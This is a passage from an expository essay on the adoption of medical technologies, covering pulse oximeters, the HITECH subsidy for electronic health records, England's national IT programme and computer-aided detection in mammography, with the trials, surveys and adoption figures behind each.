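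He admits that he has no data to prove any of this. The ear oximeter offers some support, since it measured the same thing for the same profession and failed. But it was also slower and less likely to work in patients with poor circulation, so the comparison is not clean. Anesthesiologists also had more reason to be afraid in 1983 than in 1976. Malpractice suits had multiplied from the mid-1970s, and in 1982 an American television programme, *The Deep Sleep*, told viewers that 6,000 people would die or suffer brain damage from anesthesia.

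The hospital usually had to buy the oximeter, which might have slowed adoption, as it had with the system for removing waste anesthetic gas that Fineberg studied. In *Plans Outlined to Help Departments Get Needed Safety Hardware*, William Cass (1987), who managed risk for a Massachusetts insurer, advised anesthesiologists to enlist the surgeons, who had more power in the hospital and hated to lose a patient to an anesthetic accident after a successful operation. He also suggested asking administrators whether they would want an oximeter used during their own operations. Hospitals could share a CT scanner, he pointed out, but each had to buy or lease its own monitors.

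### A rule that came after the practice

The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted its first standards for monitoring patients during surgery in October 1986. Steward writes that the society called for constant oxygen monitoring from that date, and quotes a sentence in which a method such as pulse oximetry "shall be employed". Cooper, who helped write the Harvard standards on which the society modelled its own, dates the requirement to 1989.

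Cooper is right. In the original text, which the American Society of Anesthesiologists (1987) printed the following March, skin colour and similar signs "may be adequate", and methods such as pulse oximetry "are encouraged". Steward's sentence comes from an amendment that the society's delegates passed in 1989. It took effect on 1 January 1990, according to *Further Changes in Basic Monitoring Standards Proposed* (Eichhorn, 1990). Cooper thinks almost all anesthesiologists were probably using an oximeter for every anesthetic by then.

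The society's committee deliberately left pulse oximetry out of its requirements because members worried about the machines' cost and consistency, and about whether manufacturers could supply enough of them. John Eichhorn, the committee's secretary, says in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (2020) that they knew oximetry would soon become a requirement and chose to wait for the first revision. Cooper adds that few anesthesiologists had much experience with oximetry, and that sceptics might have used a premature rule to defeat the whole idea of standards.

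In 1987, before the formal rule, the society only encouraged anesthesiologists to use oximeters. But its president said that courts were already treating the oximeter as a basic standard in liability cases, so an anesthesiologist without one risked losing a lawsuit.

Recovery rooms followed a similar path a few years later. By 1990 they were using oximeters much more, but insurers and others still reported patients harmed there by low oxygen, and the committee proposed to require oximetry from January 1992. Its chairman wanted the long delay to give hospitals time to equip themselves, so the rule was partly ahead of what hospitals were already doing.

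### What the insurers did

In the early 1980s, anesthesiologists made up 3 percent of the faculty at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for over 12 percent of malpractice payouts, according to Eichhorn. In 1987 a state-controlled insurer in Massachusetts agreed to cut the premiums of anesthesiologists who followed the society's standards and used oximetry and capnography where appropriate. *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) reports a discount of 20 percent on policies covering any accident during the policy year and 15 percent on policies covering only claims made during it.

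The insurer also moved participating anesthesiologists into lower risk classes. Their yearly premium for cover of the first kind fell from $24,268 to $17,219 by July 1990, or about $13,800 after the 20 percent discount. Insurers elsewhere followed. In Texas, a 6 percent discount in 1987 grew to 25 percent by 1990. An Alabama company that insured about 90 percent of the state's anesthesiologists outside the university hospital introduced a 20 percent discount in July 1990, and a Louisiana insurer began to require oximeters that year.

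Most of these discounts arrived when oximeters were already common, so they cannot have started the spread, though they may have led the last doctors and hospitals to adopt them sooner. The Massachusetts money came early enough to matter more, and Cass told anesthesiologists to mention it when they asked their hospitals to buy oximeters.

Claims fell. The Massachusetts insurer had received six to eight claims a year for injuries from lack of oxygen since 1975. It received six in the second half of 1987, none of them against a participating anesthesiologist. It then received none from January 1988 to March 1989 and two in the next eleven months. These numbers are small, and the careful anesthesiologists may have signed up first. A Colorado insurer that offered guidelines but no discount also reported fewer claims.

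### The trial that found no difference

The largest trial of the oximeter came out in 1993, after anesthesiologists had been using it routinely for years. Moller and colleagues randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients in Denmark to have an oximeter or not during and just after their operations. *Pulse oximetry* (Jubran, 2015) summarises the results. Staff detected low oxygen (a saturation below 90 percent) in 7.9 percent of patients with an oximeter and 0.4 percent of those without. If low oxygen was equally common in both groups, staff without an oximeter missed about 19 out of every 20 cases. In up to 17 percent of patients with an oximeter, the anesthesiologist changed the treatment at least once because of it. Yet the two groups had similar numbers of postoperative complications and deaths.

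Part of the explanation may be that most of the episodes were short and would have done no harm. The trial was also far too small to show an effect on deaths, because deaths from anesthesia are so rare. Burn, Chilton and colleagues (2014), in *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries*, put the rate at 467 per million operations in poorer countries. Even at that rate, each half of the Danish trial would have had about five such deaths. If oximeters had prevented half of the deaths in their group, two or three would have remained, and chance alone easily produces a difference that small.

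A standard formula gives the number of patients that each group of a trial needs:

n = 7.84 × (p1 + p2) / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 and p2 are the death rates without and with the device, and the constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the oximeter halved a death rate of 467 per million, each group would need about 100,000 patients. Burn and colleagues assumed a smaller benefit, a 10 percent reduction in deaths, which would take about 3.2 million patients in each group to detect.

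Complications are more common than deaths, but reviewers disagree about whether the trials were large enough to show that oximetry reduces them. Jubran reports that the Danish trial would have needed 23 times as many patients, or nearly half a million, to show a reduction. Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, judged that the trials were large enough. Both could be right. A trial of 20,000 people could reveal a fall in total complications, but if low oxygen causes only a few of them, preventing those few would hardly change the total. Cochrane also notes that the trials took place in rich countries with good nursing, and that oximeters might help more where patients get less care.

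Other researchers looked for the benefit in malpractice claims. For *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989), anesthesiologists read 1,175 closed claims from 17 insurers and judged whether more monitoring would have prevented the injury. They had enough information to decide in 1,097 cases and thought it would have in 31.5 percent of them. In 93 percent of these preventable cases, they believed oximetry and capnography together could have prevented the harm. The injuries they judged preventable were also more severe, with death as the median outcome, and cost 11 times as much to settle. However, the reviewers knew how each case had ended, which made it easier to see which alarm would have helped.

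Eichhorn's figures from Harvard do not establish that the new machines made patients safer. He counted 11 major accidents due solely to anesthesia among about a million healthy patients between 1976 and 1988, and only one happened after Harvard introduced its monitoring standards in 1985. The difference was not statistically significant. The standards also required anesthesiologists to do more than use new machines, such as staying in the room throughout the operation, which some had not always done. Eichhorn regards the 66 percent fall in Harvard's premiums between 1986 and 1991 as a form of proof, but insurers would have cut premiums whichever of these changes had made patients safer.

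Cheney and colleagues found in 2006 that claims for death or permanent brain damage had fallen independently of the new monitors. This finding is the most serious challenge to the claims evidence, because it suggests that anesthesia was becoming safer for other reasons over the same years. It does not prove that the oximeter was useless, since claims are a poor measure of how often accidents happen.

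None of this made much difference to the people using the oximeter. In the Danish trial, 94 percent of the anesthesiologists said it helped them guide treatment. They could watch the number fall, act, and watch it rise, and they reasoned that keeping oxygen normal must sometimes prevent an injury. That is a reasonable basis for adopting a cheap, harmless device, although similar confidence had misled doctors about gastric freezing.

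### An error that depends on skin colour

The requirement took effect in 1990 and applied to every anesthetized patient. That same year, Jubran and Martin Tobin published a study of patients on ventilators. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* reports that they found a reading of 92 percent reliably meant enough oxygen in White patients, but that Black patients needed a reading of 95 percent. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarises an article in a journal of the American Medical Association in which Lipnick and colleagues date the first reports of the problem even earlier.

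Oximeters tend to read too high in people with dark skin, and the error grows as the true oxygen level falls. A doctor may see a reassuring number when the patient needs oxygen. Manufacturers have mostly tested and calibrated the devices on people with light skin, so the readings are most accurate for them. Any tool can have the same weakness in groups missing from its tests.

The error is hard to notice because a reading of 94 percent looks the same whether it is right or wrong, and only an arterial blood sample can show the difference. But hospitals use oximeters partly to avoid taking those samples. In a survey of 551 critical care nurses that Jubran cites, 30 percent thought an oximeter reading could replace a blood sample in managing intensive care patients.

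In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan measured the error in routine care by comparing oximeter readings with blood samples from hospital patients. They looked for hidden low oxygen, meaning an oximeter reading of 92 to 96 percent when the blood sample showed less than 88 percent. It was nearly three times as common in Black patients as in White patients. The result came out during the Covid-19 pandemic, when doctors were using oximeters to decide who needed treatment, and attracted far more attention than the earlier studies had.

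The size of the gap varies between studies. Sjoding and colleagues pooled oximeters from several manufacturers, so their result may not hold for every model, according to *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one company's devices. Moon and colleagues describe a later analysis of 44 studies and 222,644 people, which found hidden low oxygen 1.67 times as often in Black patients as in White patients. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* finds that patients with hidden low oxygen do worse than others, but that the evidence of unequal harm between racial groups is only suggestive, because the few studies measured different things.

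The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned doctors and patients about the problem in 2021. It held expert meetings in 2022 and 2024, and in January 2025 it published draft guidance for manufacturers, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). The draft recommends testing each device on at least 150 people instead of 10, according to Undark, a science magazine. At least a quarter of them should have light skin, a quarter medium and a quarter dark, and manufacturers should measure skin tone with an instrument. The guidance is not binding, and it does not cover the cheap oximeters sold in shops as wellness products, which many people bought during the pandemic.

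The FDA had still not finalized its draft guidance on pulse oximeters in late 2026. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on a list of documents "under construction", below two lists of priorities. On 1 October 2026 the agency moved the final version up to its second list for fiscal year 2027, for documents it will publish if resources permit (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The FDA's 2013 guidance stays in place until the new version is final.

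### Where oximeters are still missing

Operating rooms in poor countries have far less money than those in North America, and no malpractice insurer offers them a discount. Burn and colleagues cite an estimate that 51 to 70 percent of operating theatres in low-income countries had no oximeter, and that about 77,000 theatres worldwide lacked one. Adoption has stalled short of its useful limit, since patients in those theatres could benefit from oximeters.

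Price is part of the reason. A standard tabletop oximeter cost about $1,000, while the charity Lifebox supplied a hand-held one for $250. Burn and colleagues calculated that giving a hand-held oximeter to every operating theatre that lacked an oximeter would cost about $19.3 million. By the usual standard for health spending in poor countries, the device would be worth buying if it prevented at least 1.7 percent of deaths from anesthesia. Their main estimate assumes 10 percent, a figure they chose after considering trials that could not measure the effect.

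Outside the operating room, adoption has been slower still. According to *Children's Oxygen Administration Strategies Trial (COAST)*, none of 17 Kenyan hospitals had an oximeter between 2002 and 2009, and only 3 of 22 had one by 2012, although official advice was to use them when assessing sick children. *Pulse oximetry adoption and oxygen orders at paediatric admission over 7 years* (Tuti, Aluvaala and colleagues, 2021) covered 132,737 child admissions at 18 Kenyan public hospitals between 2014 and 2020. Staff used an oximeter in 48.8 percent of them. The hospitals belonged to a network for sharing clinical data, so the figure may not hold for the whole country.

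Buying more oximeters would not close this gap by itself. Enoch, English and colleagues (2019), in *Variability in the use of pulse oximeters with children in Kenyan hospitals*, note that staff in poorer countries often do not use the oximeters they have, so depth of use lags behind adoption. Without a reading, doctors have to guess whether a child's oxygen is low from the child's appearance, which is a poor guide. They give scarce oxygen to many children who don't need it and fail to give it to others who do. In one study of children in hospital, 6 percent died overall, compared with 22 percent of those with low blood oxygen.

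## Electronic health records and the federal subsidy of 2009

An electronic health record (EHR) is a patient's medical file kept on a computer. It holds the patient's details, diagnoses, medicines and test results, along with doctors' orders and doctors' and nurses' notes. Many systems also check each order as the doctor enters it and show a warning if, for example, the patient is allergic to the drug.

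Anesthesiologists pressed their hospitals for pulse oximeters because the device relieved their own worry. Few doctors pressed for electronic records, because typing a note instead of writing it by hand or dictating it is extra work that mostly helps other people. American hospitals were moving slowly towards complete electronic records when Congress decided in 2009 to pay them to move faster.

### Billing first, notes last

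Hospitals began to computerize their billing in the 1960s, yet in 2008 doctors at most American hospitals still kept their notes on paper. Billing software benefits the hospital that buys it, because a hospital that sends accurate bills sooner gets paid sooner. The gains from a good clinical note go to others, such as the next doctor who reads it and the insurer that may avoid paying for a repeated test. Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*, point out that these savings spread across many public and private payers, none of which has enough reason on its own to pay hospitals higher rates to cover the cost of the system.

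Hospitals computerised in an order that fits this account. *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH* (Everson, Rubin and Friedman, 2020) reports that 84 percent of hospitals recorded patients' details electronically in 2008, but only 27 percent had doctors' notes on a computer. Fierce Healthcare's *Very few hospitals boast comprehensive EHR systems* reports that three-quarters had electronic laboratory and radiology systems.

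In *A knowledge-based taxonomy of critical factors for adopting electronic health record systems*, Castillo, Martínez-García and Pulido (2010) reviewed 68 studies of why doctors did or did not adopt these systems. The studies most often mentioned doctors' attitudes to the software, followed by its effect on their workflow, including lost time with patients and falling behind schedule. The review excluded factors that technology could not fix, such as money, so it cannot show whether doctors minded the disruption to their work more than the price.

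The same kind of hospital can be late to adopt one tool and early to adopt another. Hardly any veterans' hospitals had a CT scanner in 1980, but by 2009 all of them were adopting comprehensive electronic records. Adding them to the national survey raised the share of hospitals with such a system from 1.5 to 2.9 percent. The Veterans Administration both runs the hospitals and pays for the care, often for the rest of a patient's life, so it keeps much of the savings from good records.

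### The 9 percent figure

Ashish Jha and colleagues published the first nationally representative survey of electronic records in hospitals in March 2009. An expert panel defined a "comprehensive" system as 24 functions in all of a hospital's major clinical units, and a "basic" one as ten functions in at least one unit. Of the 2,952 responding hospitals, 1.5 percent had a comprehensive system and another 7.6 percent a basic one, according to Harvard School of Public Health's *Study finds U.S. hospitals extremely slow to adopt electronic health records* (2009). Adoption was higher in large, urban and major teaching hospitals, as it had been with CT.

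An electronic health record system cost between $20 million and $200 million. Of the hospitals without one, 73 percent said they lacked the capital and 36 percent cited resistance from doctors. Hospitals that already had a system also cited resistance from doctors as a major barrier, but they were less likely to cite the cost.

The two shares add up to about 9 percent, which became the standard baseline for judging the subsidy. Everson and colleagues think it badly understated how much hospitals had already adopted. A hospital with nine of the ten functions counted as having no electronic record. The median hospital had six, and 73 percent reported in a separate survey that they had at least partly installed a record. The share rises from 9 to 30 percent if it includes hospitals that fell so few functions short of ten that survey error might explain the gap. The definition was generous in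 one respect, because a hospital qualified even if it had the ten functions in only one unit.

Adoption in 2008 was therefore 9, 30 or 73 percent, depending on the definition. Using these figures, a forecaster could have placed the technology anywhere from the bottom of its S-curve to well past the middle.

### What the HITECH Act paid for

In February 2009 Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act as part of the economic stimulus package, offering up to $27 billion to hospitals and clinicians. Dranove and colleagues describe how hospitals obtained this money.

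A hospital first had to own a system certified under the government's scheme, which began certifying products in late 2010. The hospital then had to show "meaningful use" by using the system for a list of tasks, such as recording diagnoses, medicines, allergies and smoking status. Doctors had to enter drug orders on the computer for more than 30 percent of the patients taking medicines.

The size of the payment depended on how many patients the hospital discharged and what share of them Medicare or Medicaid covered. The hospital received the full amount in the first year, then 75, 50 and 25 percent of it in the next three years, for a total of two and a half times the first payment. It could draw on both programmes if at least 10 percent of its patients were on Medicaid. Medicare payments started in 2011, and hospitals that waited until 2014 got less.

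Medicare then began to penalize hospitals and clinicians that were not meaningful users. From October 2014 it withheld a quarter of the yearly increase in its rates from these hospitals, and this share rose to three-quarters in later years. Cuts for clinicians began in 2015.

The government also raised its requirements in stages. *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* reports that stage 1 set 15 core objectives for clinicians, mostly about recording information, and that stage 2 added more functions and encouraged clinicians to use the information to improve care. Besides the payments, the law created 62 regional centres with $657 million of federal money to help with installation, according to *Barriers to Electronic Health Record Adoption*.

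Over the life of the programme, 98 percent of eligible hospitals took part and received $21.8 billion, an average of $3.3 million each. Only 60 percent of eligible office-based providers took part, and they received $16.2 billion, an average of $31,000 per doctor. Hospitals that had bought their systems before 2009 could also claim, which greatly affected what the government got for its money.

### Did the money work?

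The federal health-IT office (ONC) published its latest count, *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records*, in June 2026.

| Year | Hospitals with an EHR | Office-based doctors with an EHR |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9% | 17% |
| 2010 | 16% | 28% |
| 2012 | 44% | 40% |
| 2014 | 76% | 51% |
| 2016 | 88% | 77% |
| 2018 | 98% | 82% |
| 2020 | 99% | 82% |
| 2022 | 99% | 84% |
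| 2024 | over 99% | 91% |

Part of the later rise comes from a change in how adoption was measured. An older edition, ONC's *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records*, counts certified systems instead of the basic set of functions from 2014 on, and so puts adoption that year at 97 percent of hospitals and 74 percent of doctors. The newer edition appears to make the switch later.

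On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, the growth rate r for hospitals was about 0.33 a year from 2008 to 2010 and about 0.70 from 2010 to 2014. At the earlier rate, 41 percent of hospitals would have had an electronic record in 2014 instead of 76 percent. For office doctors, r was about 0.32 before 2010 and 0.25 afterwards, so it did not rise when the payments began. These numbers are rough because the rates before 2010 rest on two surveys, and the second came after hospitals and doctors knew the money was coming.

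A before-and-after comparison also cannot show what hospitals would have done without the subsidy. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha tried to find out in 2017 by using hospitals that the law had shut out. They compared 4,268 eligible with 851 ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015, as Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* reports. University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) gives the average yearly gains in adoption:

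| | 2008–2010 | 2011–2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | +11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | +3.2 |

The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the second change from the first. It assumes that, without the money, adoption would have sped up as much at eligible hospitals as it did at ineligible ones. On that assumption, the law added about 8 percentage points a year to adoption. Adler-Milstein and Jha called that effect substantial but acknowledged, as quoted in Healthcare Innovation, that ineligible hospitals treat different patients, that some hospitals did not answer the surveys, and that they could not separate the effect of the payments from that of the regional centres or the certification scheme.

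The S-curve adds another difficulty, because a group near the bottom gains fewer points a year than a group in the middle with the same r. Suppose, in an invented case, that cheaper software doubles r from 0.35 to 0.70 for everyone. Annual gains would rise from 4.5 points to 8.9 for a group at 15 percent adoption, and from 1.0 to 2.0 for a group at 3 percent. The method would show a subsidy effect of 3.4 points a year although no subsidy existed. Ineligible hospitals started far lower, and from 2009 to 2013 the two groups grew at similar rates, but the gap between them in percentage points widened. The true effect could therefore be well under 8 points.

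Dranove and colleagues used a different method and reached a less favorable conclusion. They used each independent hospital's patient records from before 2009 to calculate how much money it could expect from the law, then tested whether hospitals with more to gain adopted electronic records sooner. Adoption rose from 48 percent in 2008 to 77 percent in 2011. They estimate that without the law it would have reached 67 percent in 2011 and 77 percent by 2013, so the law brought purchases forward by two years. Most of the money went to hospitals that had already bought a system or soon would have, so each extra adoption cost about $48 million.

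Dranove and colleagues counted a hospital as soon as it signed a contract for either of two advanced functions, which is why their figures start at 48 percent. Their data end in 2011, before most of the payments and all of the penalties. Adler-Milstein and Jha counted installed systems through 2015, but they too suspected that many hospitals already had long-term plans for electronic records and that the money led them to act sooner. Adoption in Chinese hospitals rose from 18.6 to 85.3 percent between 2007 and 2018, according to *Adoption of Electronic Health Records (EHRs) in China*, so growth on that scale did not require an American subsidy, though China's government was also promoting adoption. HITECH most likely sped up adoption by several years and did little to raise the level it would eventually reach.

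Office doctors responded much less than hospitals did, and earlier studies of outpatient care had also failed to find an effect. The $31,000 may not have been enough for a doctor in a small practice, who pays for the system, does the typing and loses appointments while learning it. A hospital that buys a system leaves most of the typing to its staff.

### Having a record and using it

HITECH tied its payments to use, not just purchase, which should have raised depth of use as well as adoption, but did so only in part. The conditions measured whether hospitals carried out certain steps. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services* cites critics who called the result a "check the box" programme that achieved little in advanced functions such as data-driven decision-making.

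To receive a first Medicaid payment, a doctor only had to acquire, install or upgrade an electronic health record system. Later payments required proof of meaningful use. *The impact of county-level factors on meaningful use of electronic health records*, which follows primary care doctors in Florida after their first payment, describes the submission of this proof as stalled among Medicaid providers.

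In 2017, researchers described an "advanced use" divide among hospitals. In the American Hospital Association's survey for 2015, 80.5 percent of hospitals had at least a basic electronic health record system, but only 37.5 percent had eight or more of ten functions for measuring their own performance, such as tracking how well a unit follows guidelines. The share was 41.7 percent for functions that involve patients, such as letting them message a doctor. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, had 42 percent lower odds than other hospitals of having at least eight of the performance functions.

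Rural hospitals have nearly caught up with urban ones in adopting electronic records, but they still trail in using the advanced functions. Anzalone, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records*, followed rural and urban hospitals from 2008 to 2023. By the end, nearly all hospitals in both groups had a certified system, with a difference of 0.3 percentage points. The share of hospitals with a comprehensive system rose from 2 percent in 2008 to 75 percent in 2020, but rural hospitals fell further behind as these systems spread, trailing by 10 points in 2012 and 25 in 2016. In 2023, 71 percent of urban hospitals but only 46 percent of rural ones could report infectious disease cases to health authorities directly from their electronic records. Across 16 advanced functions, the rural gap had narrowed for eight and widened for eight.

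About half of hospitals answered these surveys, and they mostly reported whether they had a function, not how often anyone used it. So even the "advanced use" figures do not fully measure depth of use.

Adoption also varied with hospital size and ownership. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-pandemic assessment*, found comprehensive systems in 84 percent of hospitals with 400 or more beds and 50 percent of those with fewer than 100. The rate was 43 percent for for-profit hospitals and 78 percent for nonprofit ones. For-profit hospitals had been prominent among the small hospitals that bought CT scanners early, perhaps because scanners, unlike electronic records, brought in fees. The most common complaint, cited by 53 percent of hospitals, was the cost of maintaining and updating their systems, which continued after HITECH's payments ended.

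### Who was left out

Acute-care hospitals could claim subsidy payments from both Medicare and Medicaid, while cancer and children's hospitals could claim them only from Medicaid. Rehabilitation, long-term care and psychiatric hospitals could claim from neither (American Hospital Association, 2016). Nursing homes received no payments either.

Early adoption of electronic records was very low among hospitals that could not receive the federal payments, according to Wolf, Harvell and Jha (2012), in *Hospitals Ineligible For Federal Meaningful-Use Incentives Have Dismally Low Rates Of Adoption*. By 2013 about 59 percent of eligible hospitals had at least a basic system, but psychiatric, long-term care and rehabilitation hospitals, which were ineligible, were still well behind, according to Rapaport (2016), in *Electronic records lag at hospitals U.S. doesn’t pay for tech upgrades*. ASPE, the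 planning office of the US health department, weighed the costs and benefits of extending the payments to such providers, but Congress did not extend them.

Providers that the subsidy left out, such as nursing homes and psychiatric hospitals, now have electronic records more often than they did, and most nursing homes had them by the late 2010s. Their adoption is hard to track, however, because the official series covers only acute hospitals and office doctors, and Anzalone and colleagues also exclude psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term hospitals. The "over 99 percent" that officials quote is the share among providers that the government paid. Patients often move from these providers to unsubsidized ones with a long list of new medicines, which someone has to re-enter by hand if the two systems do not connect.

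### Desk time, copied notes and ignored alerts

Doctors had predicted that the computer would take time away from patients. For *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016), Sinsky, Colligan and colleagues sent observers to follow doctors in four specialties through their office hours. The doctors spent more time on the record and other desk work than face to face with patients, and many reported doing more of it at home in the evening. The study had no comparison group using paper charts, which also took time, so it does not show how much of this work the computer added. AI note-taking tools are now meant to reduce the time doctors spend on records.

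Wang, Khanna and Najafi (2017), in *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes*, traced the text of daily notes at one American teaching hospital and found that doctors had copied or imported most of it and typed only a small part. Copying keeps useful history in view, but it also repeats earlier mistakes, and a reader may take the repetition for confirmation.

When a doctor orders a drug, the electronic record system may warn of an interaction or a high dose. Many of these warnings do not matter for the patient, so doctors learn to click past them, a habit known as alert fatigue. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies in which doctors overrode a large share of alerts, and in some places nearly all. Overriding is often correct, so a high rate does not by itself show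 harm. But doctors may also dismiss the rare important alert because it looks like the rest, and hospital prediction models now send their warnings through the same screens.

The most disputed evidence concerns new errors. Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) interviewed, surveyed and watched staff at a large teaching hospital that had used an order-entry system for years. Their paper, *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, describes many ways the system made mistakes more likely. Doctors had to look through several screens to see all of one patient's medicines, and some mistook the tablet sizes that the pharmacy stocked for the recommended dose. A new order did not always cancel the old one, so a patient could get both.

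Critics replied that the study covered one ageing system, relied heavily on what staff remembered, and did not count actual errors or compare them with the errors made on paper. For these reasons, the study could not show that computer ordering makes hospitals less safe overall, but the objections do not weaken its more modest finding that the software produced kinds of error that paper had not. The effects of computer ordering also depend heavily on the installation. A children's hospital in Pittsburgh reported more deaths after introducing it, while one in Seattle found no such rise.

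Certification under HITECH examined products before hospitals installed them. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* reports that the programme's checks after installation were never effective, so the government knew far more about which products hospitals had bought than about how those products worked on the ward.

The benefits to patients were modest at first. *The effect of electronic medical record adoption on outcomes in US hospitals* (Lee, Kuo and Goodwin, 2013) compared 708 hospitals in the two years before and after they adopted a system, between 2000 and 2007. Stays became 0.11 days shorter and deaths within 30 days fell by 0.18 percent. The study period ends before HITECH, and early adopters may differ from hospitals that bought a system because the government paid.

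### England's central purchase

In 2002 England began the National Programme for IT, an attempt to buy electronic records for the whole health service at once. Officials divided the country into regions and signed long contracts with a few large suppliers, each of which was to install a standard system in its region's hospitals. The hospitals and their doctors had little say in the choice of system.

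Suppliers fell years behind on the detailed hospital records, and two of the main contractors left. In 2011 the National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, concluded that the spending on those records had not been good value. Later that year the government announced that it would dismantle the programme. In the 2020s the government was still paying English hospitals to install electronic records.

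Some parts of the programme worked. Hospitals across England got digital archives for X-rays and scans, and a national network and electronic prescriptions survived the programme's dismantling. The archives suited radiologists, who could call up images without waiting for film. Radiology had also been the only branch of telemedicine to reach full use.

England's family doctors had nearly all computerised their practices before the national programme started. Unlike the hospitals, they chose their own systems and saved work from the start, because the computer printed repeat prescriptions that they would otherwise have written by hand. The government helped them with the cost, but money does not explain the difference, since the national programme also spent billions of pounds.

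## Computer-aided detection in mammography

The HITECH payments mostly sped up purchases that hospitals would have made anyway. Medicare also paid for computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on a medical image for a radiologist to check. Within a decade of the first payments, most American breast screening used CAD, but large studies of ordinary clinics found that it did not help radiologists find more cancers.

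A screening mammogram is a set of X-ray images, usually two of each breast, of a woman without symptoms. A radiologist reads the images and decides whether to recall her for more tests. About one in 200 women screened turns out to have breast cancer within a year, and radiologists sometimes overlook a cancer that is visible on the film.

### How the software worked

The first product was the ImageChecker M1000, made by R2 Technology of California. *Expanding Horizons*, a review of AI in breast imaging, describes how it worked. A laser scanner turned each film into a digital image, and two detectors ran in parallel. One picked out calcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can accompany an early cancer, by finding at least three spots brighter than a set threshold. The other picked out masses, which are larger objects with lines radiating from the centre and a change of brightness at the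 edge. R2 had trained the software on only several hundred mammograms, and it took about six minutes to process one woman's images.

According to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, the record of the agency's decision, the software marked areas for the radiologist's attention after the initial reading. It did not diagnose cancer. The radiologist was meant to read the films alone first, then go back to each marked area and decide whether it mattered. The marks can help catch oversights, but the radiologist has to check them because most are false.

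By one estimate the ImageChecker marked about 90 percent of cancers, but it also placed about two marks on the average woman's mammogram. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) calculated that, on the most optimistic view, CAD helps radiologists find 20 percent more cancers, or one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To find it, radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks.

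### A fee and a fast rise

The FDA approved the ImageChecker on 26 June 1998. The agency's panel of radiology advisers had endorsed the device unanimously, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*.

Radiologists were slow to adopt computer-aided detection (CAD), using it on less than 5 percent of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74 percent of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, that is a growth rate of nearly 0.6 a year, somewhat slower than the pulse oximeter's 0.9. In a national register of 5.2 million mammograms studied by Lehman and colleagues, the share that were digital and read with CAD rose from 5 percent in 2003 to 83 percent in 2012.

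In 2015 Medicare paid roughly $7 per examination for computer-aided detection, and many private insurers paid more than $20. A clinic that read 10,000 mammograms a year would have collected about $70,000 at Medicare's rate. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* explains the higher payment as a response to a shortage of radiologists willing to read mammograms, which insurers paid for poorly.

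Clinics were also replacing film with digital mammography in these years, and the software can process a digital image without a laser scanner. Some clinics had bought CAD before either change, and by 2001 about 10 percent of American mammography facilities had it. We therefore cannot tell from the dates how much of the rise came from the fee. But the fee gave clinics a reason to run CAD on every woman, whereas digital equipment only made it easier to run.

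### The tests behind approval

When the FDA approved ImageChecker, Oncology NEWS International reported that the device had raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88 (*FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System*). Lehman and colleagues describe the early studies that favoured CAD as laboratory work, which measured how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms.

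*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) describes an early study that used this method. The researchers checked whether the software had marked a cancer and how many radiologists had thought the same cancer worth acting on without the software's help. This shows how much CAD could help if radiologists believed every correct mark, but it leaves out how a radiologist who sees several marks decides which, if any, to believe.

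A later test did include that step. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom had a cancer that the original screening had missed. The radiologists recognised 32 percent of the cancers without CAD and 42 percent with it. The share of healthy women they wanted to recall also rose, from 17 to 24 percent.

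Those results look good because a quarter of the women in the test had cancer. With CAD, the radiologists made 58 more correct recalls and 118 more false ones, or about two false recalls for each extra cancer found. In a screening clinic, only about five women in 1,000 have cancer. If CAD shifted radiologists' decisions by the same amounts there, screening 1,000 women would lead to about 69 extra false recalls and about half an extra cancer found, or about 140 false recalls for each extra cancer. This calculation is rough because the cancers in the test were unusually hard to see.

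### Clinics before and after installation

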